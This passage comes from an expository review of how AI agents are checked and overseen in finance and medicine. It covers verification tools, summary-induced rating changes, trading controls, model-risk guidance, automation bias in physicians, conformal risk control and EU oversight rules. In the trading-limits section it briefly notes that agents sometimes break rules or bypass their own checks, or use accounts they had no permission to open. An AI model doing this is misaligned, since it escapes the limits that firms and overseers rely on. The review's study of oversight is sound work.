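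False alarms are less likely when the model can see the records behind the accounts. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 synthetic transaction records along with the statements, and the models correctly distinguished sound statements from those with one planted error. But GPT-4 completed only about 4% of full audits, which also required it to locate and explain the error, cite the relevant accounting standard and correct the statement.

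### Separate checkers

Mechanical checks on an agent's arithmetic would catch few of its errors. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 190 wrong answers by finance agents. Only two were mainly errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identities. Another 145 came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and 32 from a wrong definition, method or interpretation. For example, one agent calculated a Caterpillar division's share of total revenue (19.1%) when it should have calculated its share of the reportable segments' revenue (17.5%). Nobody checked the classification by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

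FinVerify is a checker that is separate from the agent. In its standard form, a language model extracts the numbers behind an answer and a quotation to support each one. An ordinary program discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence, then applies rules about dates, sources, units, calculations and definitions. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every rule that applies, rejects it if the program can prove a violation, and otherwise makes no decision.

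Where possible, the program uses XBRL, a format in which American companies file their accounts with machine-readable labels for what each number measures, its period and its unit. *VeriFin* (2026) had already combined these labels with a program that tests whether the numbers satisfy a formula. Guan and colleagues give the example of an answer that put Texas Instruments' current assets at $8,946 million, the exact sum of four numbers in the extract. But the formula in the company's filing also included inventory of $4,804 million, which brought the total to $13,750 million.

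The table compares FinVerify with a language model that simply judged whether each answer was right.

| Task | Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals in filed accounts | FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 17 | 94 | 4 |
| Totals in filed accounts | Model as judge | 254 | 4 | 247 | 92 | 3 |
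| FinQA calculations | FinVerify | 397 | 49 | 46 | 25 | 83 |
| FinQA calculations | Model as judge | 150 | 26 | 333 | 67 | 24 |
| Multi-step analysis | FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 65 | 135 | 67 |
| Multi-step analysis | Model as judge | 155 | 120 | 12 | 69 | 1 |

When FinVerify could check answers against filed data, only one of the 485 it accepted was wrong. On FinQA, where it had only a passage and a table, 11% of the answers it accepted were wrong. On multi-step analysis, 23% were wrong, compared with 44% of those the judge accepted. FinVerify also rejected 65 of the 167 right answers on that task. An analyst would still have to review much of this work.

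In two of the three tasks, FinVerify could read filings or tables that the judge couldn't see, so its advantage there may come largely from having more information. The researchers designed its rules around the 190 errors from the multi-step task, so it may do worse on new errors. Both checkers used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger judge with the same data as FinVerify might close some of the gap.

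A checker also needs evidence that doesn't contain the agent's mistake. A prototype built for *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) answered a question about NVIDIA's revenue with sample figures for its competitor AMD. The answer passed the program's check because every number matched the agent's own notes.

The researchers then altered one figure in each passage that a small model, Mistral-7B, used to answer questions. Checking its answers against the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, while checking them against the original caught 77%. The 77% is an upper limit, because the researchers already knew which passage was correct. Comparing repeated answers gave no useful warning of the errors, because the model's answers agreed with one another about as often as before, even though its accuracy had fallen from 50% to zero.

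### What still needs judgement

Some questions about accounts have no filed answer to check against. For example, an auditor who finds an error must decide whether it is material, meaning large or important enough to matter to investors. Auditors often start with a threshold of 5%, but Panda notes that American regulators warn against relying on a number alone.

Valuation depends even more on judgement. A common formula divides next year's cash flow by the discount rate minus the expected growth rate. If a company will generate $100 million next year and grow by 2% a year indefinitely, it is worth about $1,667 million at a discount rate of 8% and $1,429 million at 9%. A program can confirm both calculations, but it can't establish which discount rate is right. People also find it difficult to choose assumptions. The professionals in the test by Krumdick and colleagues built sound spreadsheets,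 but some assumed constant growth without a clear reason. Such a spreadsheet could pass every check in the table of accounting relationships.

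## Investment agents and the rules of financial supervisors

Investment agents often work in chains, in which one model summarises documents and another decides what to buy or sell. Researchers can test whether an agent's recommendation of a share stays the same when the agent reads a summary of the company's report instead of the full text, although no program can check whether the recommendation is right.

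### When a summary changes the recommendation

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain of two models on documents from the 100 largest US companies for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The documents were 300 management discussions, the part of a quarterly filing in which managers explain the results, and 297 transcripts of calls with analysts. The first model cut each document to a list of key points, about 4% of the original length. The second, either Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the share bearish, neutral or bullish (roughly sell, hold or buy), once from the key points and once from the full document.

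Models sometimes give a different answer when run again on the same text, so the researchers also had them reread the full documents. Rereading changed 7% of the ratings based on filings and 5.7% of those based on calls, averaged over the two models. Klement notes in *Flippin' heck* (2026) that the figures for Gemini alone were about 11% and 9%.

| What the second model read | Ratings changed, filings | Ratings changed, calls |
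|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary by GPT-5.4-mini, with instructions to keep each point's context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Summaries by two models, merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| The better supported of two models' summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Random variation explains only a small part of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 3% of its ratings when it reread the filings, but 29.9% when it read the summaries instead. Lee and colleagues also tried three other models as summarisers, and each model's summaries changed more than twice as many ratings as rereading did. When two different models summarised the same document, the ratings differed about a quarter of the time.

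The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons that put them in context. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back, the model returned to its original rating in 37% of the cases where its rating had changed, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. Missing context therefore seems to be one of several causes of the changed ratings.

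In one call, Lockheed Martin's managers said the opportunity from Golden Dome, an American missile defence programme, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They also warned that they couldn't rule out further problems with older programmes. A summary could mention the opportunity, leave out both warnings and still contain no false statements.

Nobody knows whether the rating based on the full text was right, so a changed rating isn't necessarily worse. Klement describes the changes as flips between buy and sell, but they also include milder moves, such as from buy to hold. Both rating models are small and cheap, and stronger ones might change their ratings less often.

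Some evidence that careless summaries do harm comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested two kinds of summary in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. The forecasts were less accurate with ordinary summaries than with the full documents. When an agent selected summaries by checking them against the source, the usual accuracy score improved by 8.3% over the full documents, so a summary can work better than the full document if it keeps the right information.

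### Chains in which nobody reads the middle

Klement worries that no person checks each step of such a chain. An analyst who read only the summary and the recommendation would probably find nothing wrong, because the facts in the summary are accurate. A program that compared every number with the filing would find no errors either. A missing caveat, like a test missing from a treatment plan, is easy to overlook unless someone goes back to the original document.

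Longer chains may lose more information. If a third model condenses several summaries into a briefing, it can't restore a caveat that the first model dropped. Lee and colleagues expect these losses to build up from step to step, though they tested only a single summary.

The best method in the table has an agent look up the points on which two summaries disagree and choose the summary that the source supports better. In early trials, the researchers also let the agent edit the summaries, but its edits tended to remove context that the summaries had kept, so they limited it to choosing. Unrestricted edits also made answers worse in the tests on company accounts. The method still changed about one rating in five, and its advantage over asking for context was not statistically significant.

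A firm can run this test on its own agents without knowing which recommendations are right. It needs a sample of full documents, the agent's summaries of them, and a second run on the full documents to measure how much the agent's recommendations vary when the documents stay the same. In the experiment, summarizing 300 filings cost less than $7. The forecasting product uses a similar comparison as a safeguard. When a summary changes the decision, the system tries the more careful method, and if the decision still differs, it keeps the original document.

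### Controls that trading agents lack

Some agents also place orders. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*. They reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found large gaps in the controls:

- No paper describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond.
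- No paper describes an agent that both checks where its news comes from and confirms it with another source before acting.
- Seven of the designs have public code, and none of it enforces a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model. (A stop-loss sells a holding once its price has fallen by a set amount.)
- In four of the seven, the code lacks a component that the paper or documentation describes. In one case, the missing component is the agent responsible for risk.

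The delay is a serious problem in a falling market. One popular design, TradingAgents, takes over 240 seconds to reach a decision. Wang and Saxena estimate that even an agent that trades daily should be able to react to a shock within about 10 seconds.

These are research designs, and their public code cannot send orders to a market, so the lack of a stop-loss is less alarming. A company that turned one into a product might well add the controls. But developers copy these designs, and the most widely used one has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The ratings also involve some judgement, and those based on the papers matched those based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases.

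Wang and Saxena argue that irreversible actions and close links with other actors make a faulty agent more damaging, and that both are most extreme in financial markets. They find the same controls missing in medicine and law as in finance. Their case for singling out finance is fairly weak on reversibility. A firm can often undo a bad trade by making the opposite one, usually at a loss, but a doctor can't always undo an overdose. Lawyers can often correct a filing, although a missed deadline may end the case.

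Their argument about the spread of errors is stronger. A large sale lowers the price that every other trader sees, and agents that respond to falling prices may then sell as well. Many agents also use the same models and news feeds, so they may react alike. By comparison, an overdose doesn't make other patients ill, and a false citation spreads only if another lawyer or a judge repeats it. In a simulated market, Wang and Saxena added 400 agents that sell when prices fall. This deepened a crash similar in size to the one of May 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%, without requiring any of those agents to make a mistake.

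### What supervisors ask of banks and brokers

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage the risk that such models are wrong. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

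The guidance describes four main practices. In validation, people with the right expertise examine a model's design, data and limitations, usually before the bank first uses it. They need enough independence to be objective and enough authority to have the model changed. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's output with what later happened, for example predicted loan defaults with actual ones. The bank also monitors whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Finally, it limits what it uses the model for, and analyses the risks again before extending that use.

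An agent's self-critique would not count as validation by this standard, because the reviewer isn't independent of the model it reviews. But the guidance doesn't apply to agents. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. An opinion piece in American Banker complained that this left bankers to sort out many questions about agents on their own.

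The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the same day, said that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. Supervisors also began asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for the systems that the April guidance had excluded. The framework covers ordinary agents, although it uses the term "super intelligence", because a recent executive order introduced that term for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that controls should depend more on how much harm an agent could do, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts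 internal documents.

The OCC's supervisory framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt validation to systems that change often or give varying answers, and may monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, the law firm notes, but it shows banks what an examiner may ask.

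Brokers have a different supervisor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the types that firms are beginning to explore. He warns that agents may exceed their authority, lack specialist knowledge, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. FINRA added no new rules for agents, but its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

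FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and how to restrict them. The report also recommends keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

British supervisors also expect independent validation. The blog post *Agent Risk Management* lists it as one of five principles in SS1/23, the model risk statement for UK banks. The others are identifying and classifying models, governance, sound development and use, and measures to reduce risk. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that firms told the Bank of England in February that traditional validation wouldn't be sustainable as the number of agents grew, and asked for more emphasis on testing, monitoring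 and limits on outcomes. It also reports that some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that oversees other AI. These overseers may share the errors of the agents they monitor, as AI models that review other models often do.

### How well validation fits an agent

| Practice | A model that predicts loan defaults | An investment agent |
|---|---|---|
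| Validation before use | Experts examine a fixed formula | The vendor may replace the model after the review |
| Outcomes analysis | Each loan is eventually repaid or not | A sound recommendation can lose money |
| Monitoring | Staff track one output | Staff need records of every step, tool and model version |
| Limits on use | The bank applies it only to certain loans | The bank restricts its tools, accounts and amounts |

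Model updates are probably the biggest difficulty. The April guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and validators can usually take their time examining such a method. But an agent may change overnight when its vendor updates the language model. The new version may be worse at the job, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at finding accounting errors, so a bank that had validated only the old version could be badly misled.

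The bank could repeat its tests after every update, but a small sample can miss small changes. Using 300 filings, the summary experiment estimated that the best method changed 20.3% of Gemini's ratings, with an uncertainty range of 15.7% to 25%. A test of that size could easily miss an update that raised the rate by three points. A larger sample would help, and it is cheap when the test only compares two ratings, but it costs far more when experts have to grade each answer.

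An agent's output is also harder to define. A credit default model gives a probability, but an agent might search for news, write a memo and place an order. The order may be right even though the memo is wrong, or the agent may reach the right order by using an account it had no permission to open. Outcomes analysis of the orders alone would miss both faults, so the logs that FINRA recommends are useful. They also let a firm trace a mistake to the model version that produced it.

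Validation by a single bank can't show what happens when many firms use similar agents. The April guidance tells banks to consider risks that their own models share, for example through common data or assumptions, but no bank can see how many of its competitors' agents would sell in response to the same fall in prices. Only a supervisor or an exchange could find that out.

The four practices are still useful. Independent experts can test an agent on realistic tasks, and the bank can limit the agent's tools and compare its work with later results. The weak point is the assumption that the model in use today is the same one that passed its tests last year.

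### Limits that don't depend on the model

Trading firms and exchanges have older controls that don't require anyone to estimate a model's error rate. An ordinary program checks each order before it reaches the market and rejects any above a fixed size, or stops all orders once losses reach a set level. The same limits apply whether the order came from a person, a formula or a language model.

Suppose a program limits an agent to buying $100,000 of shares per order and $500,000 per day, using only cash. If the agent adds a zero to a $50,000 order, the program blocks it. Whether the agent is wrong 1% or 50% of the time, it can't put more than $500,000 at risk in a day, so the bank doesn't have to recalculate that limit when the vendor updates the model.

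Trading limits have to be enforced outside the model. An instruction in the prompt is weaker, because even recent agents sometimes break rules or bypass their own checks. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested a separate program that can reduce or block an agent's trades. Choosing from 51 US shares, the language models recommended large holdings in companies whose prices tend to move together, and the program cut them back. There was a plausible reason for each holding, but the models did not account for the combined risk.

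Xue also told the models about the program's interventions. These reports improved some models' calibration and others' returns. But in some cases models did better over a short period with false reports or no reports, so telling a model about its limits can't replace enforcing them.

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, an automatic freeze on orders and hard loss limits, both outside the model, removed the extra fall that the 400 agents had caused. US exchanges also pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly, but this pause never started in 300 other runs in which the agents reacted to the same piece of news. The market crashed in every one of those runs that had 400 agents. A simulation can't show how a real market would behave, but these results suggest that firms shouldn't rely on the exchange to stop their agents.

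Many banks seem poorly prepared to do this themselves. According to the software vendor CIMCON, 72% of the 230 banking professionals in a Wolters Kluwer survey named either emergency shutdown procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. Wang and Saxena write that 72% of banks lack these controls, but this overstates the result, because a bank can have a shutdown procedure and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations.

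Hard limits have drawbacks too. A freeze can block a sale that would have prevented a larger loss. In a fast fall, a stop-loss may sell well below the chosen price, and if many traders use one, their automatic sales can push the price down further. A cap on the size of holdings avoids this problem because it takes effect before the fall.

Limits on size also do little to prevent small errors. If an agent places 200 orders a day of $5,000 each and 3% are for the wrong share, it makes six bad purchases a day, worth $30,000 in total. All six would be well within the limits in the example above if the daily cap were raised to $1 million. Order limits don't apply to an agent that only gives advice. If its summary leaves out a caveat and 500 clients each buy a few shares as a result, no single order will look unusual.

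## Human review, abstention and the error rate at which an agent may act alone

Hard limits cap the damage an agent can do, but a firm still has to decide whether a person should check each action first. Checking costs money and catches only some of the errors, so it isn't always worth doing.

### A cost rule for acting alone

Let p be the agent's error rate, L the cost of an error, c the cost of reviewing one case, and q the error rate that remains after review. If the agent acts alone, errors cost pL per case on average. With review, the average cost is c + qL. Acting alone costs no more than review when

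p ≤ q + c/L

Suppose a review costs $20 and 0.3% of cases are still wrong afterwards. If an error costs $50,000, as a missed court deadline might, the agent may act alone only if its error rate is at most 0.34%. If an error costs $500, as a wrong refund might, the limit is 4.3%. When errors are expensive, the cost of review hardly matters, and the agent has to be about as accurate alone as with a reviewer.

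The rule compares averages, which can hide rare but very expensive errors. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost $500 each and the other costs $10 million, the average cost is about $10,500, and the limit falls from 4.3% to about 0.5%. But a firm that had seen only 200 errors would have an 82% chance of having seen none of the $10 million ones, so it would probably set L far too low.

The acceptable error rate also depends on who bears the loss. A clinic that skips a review saves $20, while the patient bears most of the harm. If the clinic expects to pay only a tenth of a $50,000 loss, it will calculate an acceptable error rate of 0.7% instead of 0.34%. The patient may also object to an agent deciding alone, however low its error rate.

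Finally, many copies of an agent can fail together. If 1,000 clinics use the same agent, a bad update could cause the same error in all of them at once. Under the rule, those errors count the same as 1,000 errors spread over several years, which the clinics could handle much more easily.

### How well physicians catch errors

The error rate after review depends on whether reviewers notice mistakes. People tend to rely too much on automated output, which is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically.

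Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians chose to consult the recommendations.

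Three other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant belonged to, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If these physicians did as well as the first group on the other three, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors.

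Human review is a revision step, so it has a recovery rate f and a damage rate d, and the error rate after review is

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

Putting this into the cost rule gives

p ≤ (d + c/L) / (f + d)

In the trial, f was about 62%, and d, the share of diagnoses that were wrong even when the recommendations were right, was about 9.5%. At those rates, even free review would lower the error rate only if the model were wrong in more than about 13% of cases.

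This estimate is rough and somewhat unfair to the physicians. They didn't have to read the recommendations, and they saw only 66 flawed cases in total. They also couldn't examine patients, which can give a doctor information the model doesn't have. Every group had AI, so the trial can't separate the harm of trusting bad advice from the loss of good advice. Still, a firm that assumes an error rate of 0.3% after review should have evidence for it.

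Experience protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

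*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists resisted wrong advice much better. Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without an AI model, four weeks apart. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers counted only 12 where a pathologist harmfully adopted its error. These errors arose naturally, while those in the Pakistani trial were deliberate. The pathologists could also check the model's prediction against the tissue sample.

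### When review makes the result worse

A reviewer can also reject correct advice. In the pathology trial, the model's prediction was right in about 98% of the assisted readings, but the pathologists' final diagnosis was right in about 91%. If both figures use the same standard, the pathologists overruled or ignored several hundred correct predictions. They were still more accurate with the model than without it.

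In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them the answers and sources of an agent that searches medical literature. When the physicians were allowed to revise their answers, they corrected 110 and changed 23 from right to wrong, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that the agent was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answer every time.

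*AI Consilium* (2026) describes three earlier randomised trials in which doctors working with a model showed no clear advantage over the model alone. Written cases probably favour the model, because everything it needs is in the text. In a clinic, a doctor may notice that the patient is short of breath or has misunderstood a question. The results are therefore a poor argument for removing doctors, but they show that adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

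Citations had a mixed effect in the study by Chanda and colleagues. When a physician was wrong and the agent right, the physician switched to the agent's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. But when the physician was right and the agent wrong, physicians kept their right answer in only 8 of 23 cases with an apparently supportive source, compared with 23 of 25 without one. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder.

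Better warnings might help reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

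The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light may also work less well on natural errors, because other models often share them. A green light on a shared mistake could make the physician less careful. All of these studies tested doctors, so the rates for lawyers and accountants may be quite different.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

An agent can act alone on the cases it is likely to get right and pass the rest to a human reviewer, which researchers call abstention. The error rate in the cost rule must then be calculated only from the cases the agent keeps.

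Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and gets 400 wrong, an error rate of 4%. It hands over 3,000.

| How the agent picks the 3,000 | Errors handed over | Errors kept | Error rate on the 7,000 it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a good risk score | 320 | 80 | 1.1% |
| At random | 120 | 280 | 4% |

If a review costs $20 and leaves 0.3% of errors, the agent with the good risk score may act alone on the cases it keeps when an error costs up to about $2,400. If cases are selected for review at random, the limit is about $540. Both methods use the same number of reviews, so the whole benefit comes from the fact that the score identifies likely errors better than chance.

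Reviewing the selected cases is harder, because nearly 11% of those cases contain an error. If reviewers correct 60% of these errors, 128 will remain, which is more than the 7,000 unreviewed cases contain. A reviewer's record on ordinary cases may therefore be a poor guide to how well selective handover will work.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases an agent must hand over. If its overall error rate is e and the target for the cases it keeps is t, that share is

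(e − t) / (1 − t)

To cut its error rate from 4% to 1%, the agent must hand over at least 3% of its cases. Reaching this minimum requires a score that picks out only errors. The score in the example misses 80 errors, so handing over 30% of the cases isn't quite enough.

The formula can rule out a plan before anyone builds it. Kotte tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On the question-answering tasks, five of them had an average error rate of 62%, so they would have to hand over at least 58% of the questions to reach a 10% error rate on the rest. Only a more accurate agent could lower that minimum, because it holds for any score or statistical method.

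### Conformal risk control

A firm also needs to decide how high a risk score must be before the agent hands over a case. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting this threshold. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use it for agents that operate a mobile phone, where a wrong tap could send money or share private photos. It works as follows:

1. The firm chooses a budget α, the largest acceptable share of cases that end in a wrong action by the agent.
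2. It collects n test cases and establishes whether the agent's proposed action is right in each.
3. A separate model gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1.
4. For each possible threshold τ, the firm counts the wrong actions with a score of τ or less. These are the errors the agent would have carried out. Call this number k(τ).
5. The firm picks the highest threshold that satisfies the formula below.
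6. In use, the agent acts if the score is at or below the threshold and otherwise hands over the case.

The formula is

(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 test cases and an error limit of 1%, k + 1 can be at most 5.01, so no more than four wrong actions may fall below the threshold. The 1 is added because the next case could also be an error. With fewer than 99 test cases, no threshold can meet a 1% limit, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

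The guarantee holds even if the risk score is poor, but the threshold will then be low and the agent will hand over most of its cases. Feng and colleagues send the rejected actions to another model, which recommends cancelling the action, reconsidering it or asking the user to confirm.

Feng and colleagues write that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent takes on its own, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the agent didn't take. In the example with 10,000 cases, the agent's 80 errors are 0.8% of all cases, which is within a 1% budget, but 1.1% of the cases it acted on. The correct figure for the cost rule is 1.1%.

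The same formula can't be applied directly to the second figure, because it requires a loss that never falls as the threshold rises. The number of wrong actions never falls, but the error rate among actions taken can, because a higher threshold may let in many easy cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the guarantee can fail badly without this condition. Kotte uses other statistical bounds to control the error rate among the cases a model keeps.

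The guarantee also has three practical limits.

**New cases must resemble the test cases.** Technically, they must be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. A new drug, a change in the law or a model update can break this assumption. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another whose error rate was above the target, 14 of 16 still produced error rates above the target. A method that adjusts the threshold during use failed just as often. A monitor that was given the right answer to every case approved none of the 16, which was correct, but a hospital may not learn the right answer for months.

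**The guarantee is an average.** An agent that wrongly treats 0.5% of 9,000 ordinary patients and 5.5% of 1,000 patients with kidney disease has an overall error rate of 1%. This meets the budget despite the much higher error rate for patients with kidney disease. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee also averages over all the test sets the firm might have drawn. A firm with an unusually easy test set could therefore exceed its budget for as long as it keeps the threshold.

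**Ruling out rare disasters takes many test cases.** The method can limit average losses in dollars as well as the number of errors. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the largest possible loss replaces the added 1. If the worst error costs $1 million, 500 test cases can't guarantee an average loss below about $2,000 per case, even if the agent gets all of them right.

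### Adjusting autonomy as evidence accumulates

A threshold set from one round of tests will go out of date. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews ways to adjust how much a system relies on a language model as the model's track record grows. Engineers have long done this with noisy sensors, giving less weight to those that have recently performed badly. A system can also check the model more often, give the task to another source, or limit the model's choices.

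Their rule for when to check an output resembles the cost rule. The system should check when acting at once has a higher expected cost than checking, including the checker's own mistakes. They illustrate this with an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. The 100 checks therefore stopped only seven bad plans, so checking would be worthwhile only if an error cost at least 14 times as much as a check.

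Samani and Atkeson warn that a system learns only about the outputs it uses or checks. If it stops checking because the model has done well, it won't detect a decline, so it should keep checking a random sample. They add that an estimate applies only to the model, setting and kinds of input that produced it, and that shared mistakes and rare, large errors can make a model look more reliable than it is.

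Random checks are essential, but they are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose the agent keeps 7,000 cases a month and a clinic checks 350 of them at random. The clinic should find about four errors in a normal month and eight if the error rate has doubled, a difference that could easily be chance. If the reviewers miss 40% of the errors, they will find only two or three in a normal month, and the agent will look safer than it is. The clinic can correct for this by adding known errors to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

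For errors that matter even when they are rare, Samani and Atkeson prefer a separate program that blocks them, much like the order limits on trading agents. Where no such program exists, a system can ask for help when it is unsure. KnowNo, a method for robots, uses a conformal threshold to list the actions the user might want. If only one action qualifies, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks the user to choose.

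Evidence that adjusting reliance works is still limited. In one of the studies under review, a program solving Sudoku puzzles checked fewer moves and stayed almost as accurate as when it checked them all. Most of the other examples come from robotics and from searches for better materials or designs, where results usually show quickly whether an output was good. A clinic or law firm often has to wait much longer to find out, and some errors are never discovered.

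The cost rule and these warnings suggest four levels of autonomy, each of which requires more evidence than the one before.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer a draft while a person does the work | People make fewer errors with the draft than without it |
| 2 | Act after a person approves | Reviewers catch enough known errors in realistic conditions |
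| 3 | Act alone on low-risk cases and hand over the rest | The error rate on the cases it keeps is below the cost limit |
| 4 | Act alone on all cases of one type, with random checks | The error rate on all of them is below the limit, and a separate program blocks the worst errors |

An agent's level should apply only to a particular task. The same agent might renew a hotel booking at level 4 and draft a contract at level 1. After a model update, it should return to a lower level until the firm has repeated the tests. Level 2 isn't automatically safer than level 3, because a reviewer who has to approve every case may pay less attention than one who sees only the doubtful ones.

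### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and can include AI in medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

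The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for hospitals, banks and others that use a high-risk system. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

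None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set new dates in July. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (both examples are from Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*). Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent could lose this exemption if regulators treat a new language model as a significant change.

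Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did much worse when that output contained errors. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A hospital could comply with both and still not know whether its reviewers improve or worsen the agent's decisions.

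## Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewal

Utah has agreed to increase an AI agent's autonomy in steps, in a trial with real patients. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a New York company, and renews prescriptions first written by a doctor or other licensed professional. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, as Perrone explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the office can change how state rules apply to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period.

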